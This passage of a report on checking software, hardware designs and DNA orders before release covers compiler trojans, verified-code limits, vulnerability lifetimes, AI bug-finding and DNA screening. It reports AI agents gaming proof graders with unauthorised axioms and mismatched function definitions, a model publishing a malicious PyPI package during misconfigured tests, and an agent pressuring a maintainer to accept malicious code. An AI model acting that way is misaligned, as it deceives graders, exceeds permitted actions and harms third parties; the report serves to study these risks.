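Thompson changed a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password of his. The login program's source was clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed the change, so he added a second one. Programmers normally compile a new version of a compiler with the old version, and Thompson made his compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the result. He compiled this altered source once, installed the resulting compiler, and put the original source back. From then on, compiling the clean source with the installed compiler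 produced another compiler with both changes. Someone could read every line of both programs' source and find nothing, so Thompson concluded that no scrutiny of source code protects a user who can't trust the tools.

A release gate for the pump-control library has this problem even if nobody has rigged the compiler as Thompson described. If the gate proves something about the source but the firm uploads a compiled file, the proof applies only if the file was compiled faithfully from that source. Somebody may have compiled an older version by mistake, or an intruder may have replaced the file after the check.

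*Reproducible builds* deal with much of this. Two people who compile the same source usually get slightly different files, because the tools record details such as the time and the folder name. In a reproducible build, the developers remove these differences and publish the exact versions of the tools, so anyone who repeats the build gets the same file, bit for bit. Several independent people can compile the library and compare their files with the one in the registry. If the files match, the released one came from that source and those tools. An intruder who wants to slip in a different file has to corrupt everybody's build.

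If everybody uses Thompson's compiler, however, everybody gets the same corrupted file. David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, developed a test for this case called diverse double-compiling. Let A be the suspect compiler, S its source code, and B an unrelated compiler:

X = S compiled with B

Y = S compiled with X

Z = S compiled with A

X and A will be different files because B produces different machine code. But if A was built faithfully from S, X and A both do what S describes, so they produce the same output from the same input, and Y and Z will be identical. If Y and Z differ, something in A does not come from S. The test assumes that compiling is repeatable and that B doesn't contain a matching trick. It replaces trust in one compiler with the much weaker assumption that two unrelated compilers are not corrupted in the same way.

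### What a proof covers

The code-translation example from Dalrymple and colleagues shows the limits of what a proof guarantees. Suppose an AI system translates a program from C into Rust, a newer language that prevents many memory errors. Researchers have produced such translations with proofs only for simple programs. The last column below adds what each part of the guarantee does not cover.

| Part | Content | What falls outside |
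|---|---|---|
| Specification | the new program is equivalent to the old one in the relevant program state | faults that the old program already had |
| Specification | the new program has none of a list of classes of security hole | classes that are not on the list |
| World model | constraints on the program's inputs | inputs that break the constraints |
| World model | what an attacker can and cannot do | attackers who can do more |

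The maintenance program's 16-bit counter jumps to a negative number after 32,767 pump cycles, and a fully equivalent translation will have the same fault. If the world model limits the count to 32,767, the verifier can accept a translation that does anything at all beyond that point. The proof is correct in both cases. Requiring equivalence to the old program is sensible because it is much easier to write down than "works correctly", but it doesn't rule out faults the old program already has.

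Long use also weakens a guarantee, because the world model has more occasions to be wrong. Dalrymple and his co-authors give a simple bound for this. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the program meets its specification for *n* steps. Then the program meets it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a million and one step per second, the bound is about 92 percent for a day (86,400 steps) and about 7 percent for thirty days (2,592,000 steps). These are lower bounds, so the real probability may be far higher. But a release gate can give a strong guarantee over years of use only with a world model that is almost never wrong, and a tank program with ordinary sensors may not have one.

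The assumptions in verified software do fail in practice. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems whose authors had proved them correct. A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay consistent even when some of them crash or messages go astray, and programmers find such systems notoriously hard to get right. IronFleet and Verdi each keep identical copies of a service on several machines, and Chapar is a shared data store. The researchers read the code, bombarded the systems with damaged network traffic and file errors, and found 16 bugs:

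| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server assumed that a client's request always arrives in one piece, and crashed when it didn't |
| Verification tools | 3 | with an incompatible library installed, IronFleet's tools could approve incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not rule out carrying out a request twice |

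In more than eight months of looking, they found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules that keep the machines in sync. They found many bugs of this kind in unverified systems, even mature ones, so the proofs had worked as intended. Nearly all the bugs they did find in the verified systems came from a few hundred lines at the edges, where the verified code met something its developers had described but not verified.

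In Chapar, for example, the proof that copies stay consistent was valid for a reliable network, but the servers exchanged updates over a simple protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. When the network delivered an old update twice, a server applied it again and overwrote a newer value.

In another case, a client of Verdi could put a line break and a second command inside the name of a data item. The server's connecting code passed the name on as two commands, and later requests returned the wrong values. The proof did not cover this code. The flaw was in the file that a release gate would inspect, so a gate could have found it, but only by testing the parts outside the proof. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit that does this and detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

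The study covered only three systems and 16 bugs, and the systems were research prototypes. The researchers also focused on the source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere, such as in the operating system. Still, the study suggests that where a proof exists, inspectors should focus their testing on the specification, the tools and the connections to the outside world.

### How well AI agents write verified software

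A gate that requires proofs is practical only if someone can produce them with reasonable effort. AI systems are already good at producing them for single functions. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis supervised by Tegmark, Yao (2026) gave models 423 specifications in Lean and asked for code with a proof, accepted by Lean's checker, that it met the specification. With up to 50 model calls per task and a tool for searching Lean's mathematical library, GPT-5.4 solved 95.0 percent.

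Real software consists of many functions in many files, and a proof about one function often depends on facts about others. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this with 43 software projects rewritten in Lean, 30 from widely used Python libraries and 13 from projects already verified in other languages. Together they contain 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. The agents could edit files and run Lean, and had 90 minutes for each project. In one setting they wrote both the code and the proofs, and in the other they proved facts about code they were given.

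| Agent | Projects fully solved, code and proofs | Projects fully solved, proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 43 | 10 of 43 |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | 2 of 43 | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 43 | 2 of 43 |

For 10 of the projects, no agent produced a full solution in either way. The gap between the two GPT-5.5 rows shows how much the results depend on the effort the user pays for. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 were still writing proofs when time ran out, so a longer limit might have raised their scores. These figures will date quickly as new models appear, and they are better read as a minimum for what agents can do.

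The best agent proved 87.3 percent of the individual specifications when it also wrote the code, but completed only 63 percent of the projects. The second figure is the one that matters for a release gate, because a single unproved specification can be the one that would have caught the bug. The projects have about 63 specifications each on average, and if each proof failed independently, the chance of completing a typical project would be 0.873⁶³, or about 1 in 5,000. The agent did far better because its failures were clustered. Ye and colleagues found that the unproved specifications in a project typically depended on a few shared invariants that the agent had never discovered. In the median fully solved project, by contrast, over 70 percent of the lines of proof were in helper theorems, many of which agents reused across several specifications.

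Agents also tried to pass without doing the work. The graders rejected 14 percent of the best agent's unfinished specifications as cheating. To guard against this, they copied only the permitted parts of each agent's work into a fresh project and refused any new axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. They also searched for declarations that make Lean reason about one definition of a function while the computer runs another. With such a declaration, an agent could have submitted a valid proof about a different program from the one that runs, reproducing Thompson's problem inside the proof system.

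In five cases, agents made a more innocent kind of substitution, writing a simpler method than the original project used, one that was easier to verify. They proved all 250 specifications in these cases, compared with 201 when they had to work with the original code. Ye and colleagues judged the new code correct but less efficient, and the specifications evidently did not require speed. The loss of speed is acceptable for many programs, but it might not be for `fill_to`, because a correct calculation of when to close the valve is useless if it finishes after the tank is full. A gate that checks proofs would accept the slow version unless the specification included the time limit.

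Vero leaves out this last task because it gives the agents their specifications. Writing specifications is hard even for careful people. Human reviewers checked every specification in Vero, and agents could also submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy, that several contradicted each other, or that the reference code violated them. The proofs exposed several errors that the reviewers had missed.

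Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't catch a specification that is consistent but wrong. Suppose the pump firm's specification sets the limit at 95 cm, but the tank at one plant is 80 cm deep. An agent can write a program that meets this specification, and Lean's checker will accept the proof, but the tank will overflow because the program doesn't close the valve until 95 cm.

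## How long do flaws stay hidden in released software, and what does AI change?

The wrong 95 cm limit is a latent defect, and it could go unnoticed for years if every other tank is deep enough. Vulnerabilities are latent defects that an attacker can exploit, for example to read private data or take over a machine, and researchers can measure how long they last. Large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, keep a dated record of every change, so a researcher can compare the day a vulnerability entered the code with the day somebody removed it.

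### Four years on average

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) made this comparison for 11 C and C++ projects, including the core of the Linux operating system, the Firefox browser and PHP, a language that runs on the servers behind most websites. They started with 11,959 entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities and found the changes that fixed 5,914 of them.

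A fix is easy to date, but the origin of the flaw is not. The researchers looked at the lines that a fix removed, and at the lines next to code that it added, and found when somebody had last changed each of them. They averaged those dates, giving more weight to a change that accounted for more of the lines. Suppose a fix removes four lines, three from a change in 2014 and one from a change in 2018:

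(3 × 2014 + 1 × 2018) / 4 = 2015

The estimated origin is 2015. The researchers tested the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins people had already traced by hand, and it overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days. Estimates for single vulnerabilities were much less accurate, with a standard deviation of 933 days in the errors, but errors in opposite directions mostly cancel in an average. For an average over 100 vulnerabilities, the margin of error is about 176 days.

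| Project | Mean lifetime (days) | Median lifetime (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium, the code behind the Chrome browser | 758 | 585 |
| Firefox | 1,339 | 1,082 |
| Linux core | 1,733 | 1,364 |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 2,602 | 2,509 |
| PHP | 2,872 | 2,676 |
| All 11 projects, counting each vulnerability once | 1,501 | 1,078 |

The overall mean is a little over four years, and PHP's is almost eight. These figures cover only vulnerabilities that somebody found and fixed, so they leave out any that are still undiscovered, however old.

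Other measurements use different definitions but also run to years. In its *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), GitHub, the largest host of open-source projects, put the time to detection at about four years and warned that its method probably overstates it. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that half of vulnerabilities remain unfixed for more than a year. *Open Source, Open Threats* (2025) gives averages of 847 to 1,473 days for different collections of software packages, but describes this as the time maintainers take to resolve a reported vulnerability. That is a different quantity, so the agreement with the other figures may be a coincidence.

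### What years of quiet use prove

The lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured follow an exponential distribution closely, up to about 5,000 days. The share of vulnerabilities still in the code after *t* days is roughly

e^(−t / 1,501)

| Time since the vulnerability entered the code | Share still there |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 98% |
| 90 days | 94% |
| 1 year | 78% |
| 5 years | 30% |
| 10 years | 9% |

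In this exponential model, a vulnerability that has lasted five years is no more likely to be found tomorrow than one introduced last week. Holding a program back for another month, under the scrutiny these projects normally get, would expose about 2 percent of its vulnerabilities.

People often trust an old program because it has caused no trouble, and the same formula shows how much that trust is worth. Suppose there is an even chance that a program contains one vulnerability of this kind. If nobody has found it after a year, the chance that it is there falls only from 50 percent to 44, and after five years to 23:

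0.78 / (1 + 0.78) = 44 percent

0.30 / (1 + 0.30) = 23 percent

The projects also did not get faster at finding vulnerabilities. The average lifetime of those fixed in a given year rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it more likely that developers were adding vulnerabilities at least as fast as they removed them. If developers had instead caught up and were clearing out old vulnerabilities, young ones should have become rarer among the fixes, but the distribution of lifetimes kept its shape and stretched. They also found that vulnerable code is younger than code in general, and that the gap is growing in Chromium, so the oldest parts of a project may slowly become sound.

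These lifetimes reflect human review aided by the automatic tools of the time. The most important of those was *fuzzing*, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Open-source projects began to use modern fuzzers widely around 2016. The researchers expected lifetimes to rise briefly, as fuzzers found old vulnerabilities, and then to fall. In Linux they saw neither the rise nor the fall. Memory errors, which fuzzers are best at finding, followed the same trend as the rest. A fuzzer found two of the longest-lived vulnerabilities, both about 13 years old, in Linux's USB code, where fuzzing had found vulnerabilities before. However, the catalogue leaves out most of the 3,000 or more Linux bugs that developers fixed after that fuzzer reported them, so it may understate what fuzzing achieved.

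### PHP2Shell

On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released urgent fixes for two vulnerabilities that researchers named PHP2Shell. An attacker could use them to read a server's memory and, in some setups, run programs on it without logging in. About 70 percent of websites reportedly run PHP. According to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026), the affected versions go back to PHP 5.4, which is more than ten years old.

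Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) traces the vulnerability to an old design decision. When PHP runs out of memory, it stops its current work and starts to clean up. If it was halfway through building a piece of data, the clean-up code treats the unfinished data as complete. Ordinary website visitors would rarely trigger this, but an attacker can do it on purpose.

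The flaw was less hidden than its age suggests. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, who works on formal verification at IIT Delhi, writes in the *Indian Express* that researchers raised the possibility of such attacks in 2004 but could not produce a working one. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない* (2026), a Japanese account of the affair, reports that a developer noticed signs of one of the two vulnerabilities in 2024, while fixing problems found in a security audit. Nobody had shown an attack, so the developers put other work first. The proposed fixes also risked breaking existing programs, and the developers could not agree on one.

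Then Calif, a security company, began an audit on 30 July 2026, and by 11 August one of its researchers had reported a way to run code remotely. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, added another route of attack on 24 August. Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world's websites* says that Calif's researcher used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The security consultant Daniel Card stresses in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that a human decided where to look, building on the bug from 2004. So AI seems to have contributed mainly by turning an old suspicion into a working attack. People had failed at that step, and the working attack finally made the repair urgent.

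The flaw was in the code at every release, so in principle a check at release could have found it. But in 2024 an inspector would have had only a suspicion, and acting on it would have held back new versions of PHP, the language behind most websites. *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026) describes an older PHP flaw that Calif found with AI in May.

### How much AI finds, and how much it misses

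AI models have greatly increased the number of flaws found in released software. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for vulnerabilities, said in November that it was finding several a week in targets where it once found a few a year.

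The largest count comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos models to organisations that look after critical software. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. The figure comes from Anthropic and is based on a survey of some of the partners.

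An AI model can report flaws that aren't real and overrate ones that are. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* describes a check on 1,752 findings in open-source code that the model had rated high or critical. Security firms, and in part Anthropic itself, confirmed that 90.6 percent were real and that 62.4 percent of all the findings deserved the rating. Small teams also have to handle reports from many sources. Since July, PHP's security volunteers and contractors have published 15 vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

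For a release gate, how many bugs a model misses matters more than how many it finds. To measure misses, Anthropic tested a model on 21 bugs that people had already found, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). These were *logic bugs*, in which a program breaks a rule it should follow, often without crashing. They came from a database and three libraries that compress data or read images. Researchers gave the model the code from before each fix and counted a bug as found if the model supplied an input on which the old and fixed versions behaved differently.

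Given only the code, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs by reviewing the code and 8 by attempting informal proofs that the code was correct. When the researchers also told the model which rule each bug broke, it found 20 by review and all 21 by attempting proofs. Part of this improvement came from the hint each rule gave about where to look. Still, a producer who writes down a program's rules before release gives a checker much more useful information, provided the list includes the rule the program breaks.

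Newer models did much better on the same code:

| Model, reviewing the code without the rules | All 21 bugs | The 9 bugs that no model remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 15 | 5 |

The last column is the fairer comparison. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing the code, the newer models recalled most of those that had become public by 2024, probably from their training data. Mythos 5.2 still found more than half of the unfamiliar bugs, and Sonnet 4.5 found none. An unchanged program that passed a release check with Sonnet 4.5 as its reviewer might well fail the same check with Mythos 5.2. Approval therefore depends on when the check is run, and a producer can repeat the check on software already in use whenever a better reviewer appears.

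The test runs also turned up 316 other bugs in old versions of the same projects. Maintainers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them, and Anthropic was reporting the remaining 127. An AI judge, rather than a person, had verified the findings and removed duplicates, so the number of new bugs is provisional until maintainers confirm it.

### Proofs about 123 libraries

Reviewers and fuzzers can both miss a flaw, so Anthropic also tried proofs. On 22 October 2026 it announced results from a project with Theorem, a program verification company. According to RBC-Ukraine's Russian-language report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, the project covered 123 open-source libraries and 239 of their entry points, the places where other programs call them.

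The libraries already had fuzz tests, which can try only some of the possible inputs. Claude turned each test into a mathematical specification and wrote a proof that the entry point would not fail on any input that met stated conditions. Rocq, an established proof checker, checked the proofs. When a bug made a proof impossible, Claude could fix the code and prove the fixed version.

Anthropic says the work exposed hundreds of bugs, including some that "had eluded detection for years, despite trillions of test runs". One was in an image decoder and appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. Fuzzers complete so many runs by keeping most inputs small, so they would be unlikely to trigger it. Another was in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read XML files.

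Rocq confirmed the proofs, but the number of bugs is Anthropic's own figure. Rocq, like Lean, would not detect a wrong specification. Sundararajan doubts that the process can be fully automated, without human developers to compare the formal description with the code.

The proofs are also narrower than "verified" suggests. Most of them show only that a library won't crash or misuse memory, and `fill_to` could meet that standard while the dairy's tank overflowed. They cover machine code rather than source code, so a compiler like Thompson's could not insert anything after the proof. But the machine code is for RISC-V processors, and most servers and laptops have other kinds, for which a compiler produces a different file. The proofs also assume a simulated Linux system and a program that does one thing at a time. They therefore don't cover the use of these libraries on an ordinary server,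 although a bug that the work exposed may well exist there too.

### More code and the stock of hidden flaws

AI also writes much of the code that needs checking. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its own software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure comes from the company that sells Claude, and it measures how much code Claude wrote, not how many flaws that code contains.

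A simple formula relates the flaws that developers add to the flaws that checkers remove. If developers add *r* vulnerabilities a year, and each lasts *T* years on average, the number in the code settles at

N = r × T

A project that adds 50 vulnerabilities a year (an invented figure), with the average lifetime of 4.1 years, has about 205 hidden vulnerabilities at any time. If AI doubles the amount of code added each year and the new code is as flawed as the old, that number eventually rises to 410. The developers can keep it at 205 by halving the lifetime to about two years, or by improving the release check so that it removes half of the vulnerabilities that would otherwise be released.

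The stock of flaws would grow slowly, to about 249 after the first year of doubled output, so a project could look healthy for some time while the stock was on its way to doubling. The calculation also depends on how flawed AI-written code is. If it had half as many vulnerabilities per line as human-written code, doubling the output would not add any vulnerabilities.

A shorter hidden lifetime is not always an improvement, because attackers may be the ones who find the flaw. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that Amazon detected attempts to use PHP2Shell about four days before the vulnerabilities became public. Amazon could not tell how the attackers had learned of them.

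### When release is the harmful step

In these examples the producer meant to release useful software. An AI agent can also release something harmful on purpose, in which case uploading it is the dangerous act.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that people had misconfigured. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, the main public registry of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A check at release could have refused the upload without analysing the code, because a model under test should not publish to a public registry. But the check would have needed to know that the registry was real, and a misconfigured test may lead it to treat the registry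 as simulated.

The other case comes from a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. An agent pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused. The check happened on the receiving side, where someone who knew the project could reject the contribution. This kind of check depends on the maintainer's judgment and patience, and the agent was trying to weaken both.

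### How often hidden flaws do harm

Most vulnerabilities probably never hurt anyone. Hackaday reported in November 2026 that VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, had counted 100,000 published that year. Attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, about 1.4 percent. The number exploited is a minimum, because victims don't notice or report every attack.

The known damage from a flaw can be much smaller than the danger it poses, as PHP2Shell shows. The American cybersecurity agency CISA added both vulnerabilities to its list of those that attackers have exploited, and several governments took websites offline as a precaution. Three weeks after the fix, according to ITPro, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet. An attacker needed to know the exact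 version of PHP on the server, which made a real attack harder than a demonstration. The number of confirmed break-ins may still rise. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, told Information Age that they usually come to light weeks or months later.

A flaw can also do harm without an attacker. In July 2026 Microsoft installed a fix on the gateway servers that carry traffic for its office software. The fix contained a fault that grew worse on machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had tested the fix on smaller machines. The fault did no harm for over three months. In November Microsoft moved the traffic of its Teams chat service onto the gateways that also served e-mail, while about 14 percent of their capacity was offline for another reason. Servers failed and passed their load to others, which failed in turn, until more than 80 percent had stopped responding.

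During the outage, a dosing system at a German hotel put too much chlorine into a swimming pool, and the safety system's e-mail alarm never arrived. Fifteen guests were affected, and four went to hospital. No vulnerability catalogue would list the gateway fault. A test on larger machines might have caught it, but nobody testing the gateway at Microsoft could have known that a pool alarm depended on it.

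Nobody can yet tell from such records how often AI-written flaws cause harm. A catalogue entry describes a flaw and its fix, but seldom shows whether a person or a model wrote the faulty line. The vulnerabilities that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured date from before AI agents wrote much code. At the pace they measured, 78 percent of the vulnerabilities that enter a program are still there a year later. AI reviewers may get them fixed sooner, but much of the AI-written code now in use is little more than a year old, so a low count of known harms would be unsurprising even if the code were badly flawed.

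## Can physical designs and DNA orders be checked before anything is made?

Checking a physical design before manufacture matters more than checking software before release, because developers can fix a released program by sending users an update, but a steel bracket stays as it was made. The check is also more likely to work for many physical designs, because engineers understand the laws that govern steel far better than the producer of a software library knows the programs that will run alongside it.

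### What a proof about a bracket covers

Suppose an AI agent draws the pipe bracket that a machine shop will make. It is a flat steel plate with one end welded to a wall and the pipe resting on the other. The load bends the plate, and the stress is highest at the weld:

stress = 6 × F × L / (b × h²)

Here F is the load in newtons, L is the distance from the wall to the pipe, b is the width of the plate and h is its thickness, all three in millimetres. The stress comes out in megapascals (MPa). The drawing specifies a load of 400 newtons, about the weight of 41 kg, at 100 mm from the wall, and a plate 30 mm wide and 10 mm thick:

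6 × 400 × 100 / (30 × 10²) = 80 MPa

Ordinary structural steel starts to bend permanently at about 250 MPa, so the bracket holds the pipe easily. But steel can crack at a much lower stress if the load comes and goes many times, which engineers call fatigue. They predict it with rules fitted to tests. For a weld like this one the rule might be:

cycles = 2,000,000 × (80 / stress)³

Engineers make such rules conservative, so that about 95 percent of welds last longer than calculated. If the full load comes and goes 1,000 times a day, the bracket should last at least 2,000 days, or about five and a half years.

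This one calculation covers many cases because stress rises steadily with the load and the distance. A bracket that survives 400 newtons at 100 mm also survives smaller loads and shorter distances, so engineers need to check only the worst combination in its *design envelope*, the set of conditions it must withstand. Checking only the extremes would not work for the pump-control library, because a planted trigger can depend on one value in the middle of the range.

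Engineers can also add a safety margin. A plate 14.2 mm thick would carry 800 newtons for the same 2,000,000 cycles, so 42 percent more steel doubles the permitted load. Programmers have few equivalents, since a program that handles a million inputs correctly can still fail on the next one. The same equation also applies to steel at the dairy and at the pump firm, whereas the servers and programs around a library change whenever their owners update them.

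About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but engineers later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues credit a deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering, though better materials and inspection presumably helped too.

### Where the guarantee ends

The proof about the bracket ends at the edge of its envelope. The table shows what the same two formulas give when somebody departs from the drawing:

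| What happens | Stress (MPa) | Cycles | Time until the guarantee runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder follows the drawing | 80 | 2,000,000 | 5.5 years |
| The builder hangs the pipe 150 mm from the wall | 120 | 593,000 | 593 days |
| The shop uses plate 8 mm thick | 125 | 524,000 | 524 days |
| The builder hangs a pipe twice as heavy | 160 | 250,000 | 250 days |
| The pipe shakes at full load ten times a second | 80 | 2,000,000 | 2.3 days |

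In every row the stress stays well below 250 MPa, so the bracket looks sound when the builder fits it. Each departure from the drawing creates a latent defect that no check of the drawing could find. The formulas also leave out rust, so a bracket in salty air could crack early even if everybody followed the drawing. In that case the fault would lie in the world model.

A guarantee about a bracket is an assume-guarantee contract, like the one for `fill_to`, in which the assumption is about the loads. A builder can check this assumption with a weighing scale and a tape measure, and the designer can enforce part of it, for example with a clamp that fits only the specified pipe.

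A second bracket helps less than it seems to, because the two may not fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, both fail with probability at most 1/n². Two brackets that each fail once in a thousand cases would then fail together once in a million. But even if each bracket is designed to carry the pipe alone, a pipe that is far too heavy can break both. The two reference units on Ariane 5 failed together for the same kind of reason.

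### An altered propeller

A proof about a drawing also assumes that the shop makes what the drawing shows. In *dr0wned* (2017), Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues tested what can happen if an intruder changes the design before the part is made. In their scenario, a drone owner prints replacement propellers on a desktop 3D printer from a design file someone else made. The researchers acted as the intruder and replaced this file with an altered one.

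They compared the two designs with the drone taped to a table. A propeller printed from the original file ran at more than 15,000 revolutions a minute for over five minutes. One printed from an altered file broke at 10,457 revolutions a minute after about ten seconds. With four original propellers, the drone flew normally for more than five minutes. The researchers then replaced one with an altered propeller, which worked normally through three rapid climbs and broke during the fourth, 1 minute and 43 seconds into the flight. The drone fell and shattered, destroying its camera and one of its motors.

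Belikovetsky and colleagues claim only that the change would escape a simple visual inspection. Running the part at full speed on a table for five minutes would very probably have exposed it. Their evidence is a single flight with a plastic part from a home printer. They argue that similar attacks could work on industrial machines that print metal parts, but they did not test this.

A release check at the designer's firm would have correctly approved the original file, because the intruder changed it afterwards. The owner could compare their file with the designer's published copy, as people do with reproducible builds. An intruder who controls the owner's computer might fake that comparison, but could not easily fake a test of the finished propeller.

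### Circuit boards and chips designed by AI

AI agents already design electronic hardware, and researchers check the designs with software before anybody makes them. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *RAC*, gave nine models 98 tasks on printed circuit boards, which hold a device's chips and the copper tracks between them. The agents had to place components, route tracks or repair a faulty layout. A layout passed only if it met every constraint, including minimum spacing, complete connections and a capacitor close to the chip it serves.

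In the researchers' own method, the agent states relations, for example that capacitor C1 must be close to chip U1. Engineering software then works out the coordinates, and separate checkers test the finished layout against the general rules and the stated relations. If a check fails, the agent receives the conflicting constraints and can try again.

| Who decides what | Layouts that passed every check (average of nine models) |
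|---|---|
| The agent gives exact coordinates | 23.2% |
| The same, with a tool for arithmetic | 21.0% |
| The agent passes on the requirements and the software decides the rest | 74.0% |
| The agent states relations and the software works out the coordinates | 90.9% |

With the last method, the best model passed 95.9 percent of the tasks and the weakest passed 77.6 percent. The choice of method affected the pass rate far more than the choice of model.

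Zheng and colleagues say that their results depend on the coverage and correctness of their checkers, and that their method does not handle requirements nobody can write as a test. The constraints they list concern spacing, connections and position, so a board might meet all of them and still overheat in a closed cabinet. They warn that automatically generated designs may have physical consequences outside research, and that anyone who uses such designs there needs engineering review and tests on real hardware.

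There is less evidence for mechanical parts. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, Text2CAD-Bench, on which the share of geometrically invalid AI-made models rose sharply as shapes became more complex. A geometrically valid part can also be unsafe, since the bracket in the example would be a valid shape at any thickness.

According to *AgentDV* (Goli, Liu and colleagues, 2026), checking takes about 50 to 60 percent of the time spent on a custom chip. In the system the paper describes, a language model writes tests for a chip design, runs them in a simulator, and then writes more tests for the parts they didn't reach. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the tests ran an average of 74.5 percent of the lines in the design. That figure overstates how much the tests checked, because a test can run a line without checking its result.

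On average, 80.9 percent of the tests that could run also passed on designs the researchers took to be correct. Many of the failures were presumably false alarms. Neither figure measures how many real faults the tests would catch.

Goli and colleagues also describe a weakness in earlier systems, where a language model writes a *reference model*, a program that predicts what the chip should do. If the reference model is wrong, a faulty design can pass the test. For example, a model might misread a specification that sets a tank alarm at 95 percent as 59. If it makes the same mistake in the design and the reference model, the two agree and the test passes. Goli and colleagues avoid this for the chip's registers, the small storage cells through which software controls it, by taking the expected values from the chip's own register list. They call this a first layer. The design team still has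 to find a trustworthy source for the rest of the chip's expected behaviour.

### What DNA suppliers check

A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA usually sends the sequence as a text file to a synthesis company, which makes the molecule and ships it. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) calls these companies the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists.

Many of the large DNA synthesis companies already screen orders voluntarily. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, the company compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks for anything suspicious about the customer, and then fills, delays or refuses the order.

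The second check makes DNA synthesis unusual among the five kinds of artifact. Unlike the pump firm, a synthesis company knows its buyer and can ask what the DNA is for, so before release it learns something about who will use it and how. It can approve a sequence for one laboratory and refuse it to another. The buyer may still misstate the purpose or pass the material on.

Suppliers also need to check customers because most flagged orders are harmless. As an invented example, suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, ten of them from people who mean harm. If the software flags nine of those ten and 1 percent of the rest, it flags about 10,000 orders, of which nine are dangerous. Refusing them all would block thousands of legitimate experiments, so somebody has to check the customer behind each flagged order.

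One supplier that doesn't screen can undo the screening done by the others. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's synthesis providers at about 34 percent and warns that customers could route orders around a purely American rule. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets a 2030 target of more than 80 percent of suppliers screening both orders and customers. Even if that target were met, up to one in five suppliers would not do both, and a buyer who knew which ones could go straight to them. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants public information to leave bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

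Splitting a DNA order among several suppliers defeats screening when each supplier checks its orders one at a time. The proposed remedy is for suppliers to share their records.

### Resemblance and function

Computers can quickly compare a DNA sequence with a list of known threats, but the comparison doesn't reliably show what the molecule does, because very different sequences can do the same thing and nearly identical ones can have different effects. To judge function, a supplier has to predict what the sequence will produce and how that will act inside a living thing. A list also covers only threats already identified.

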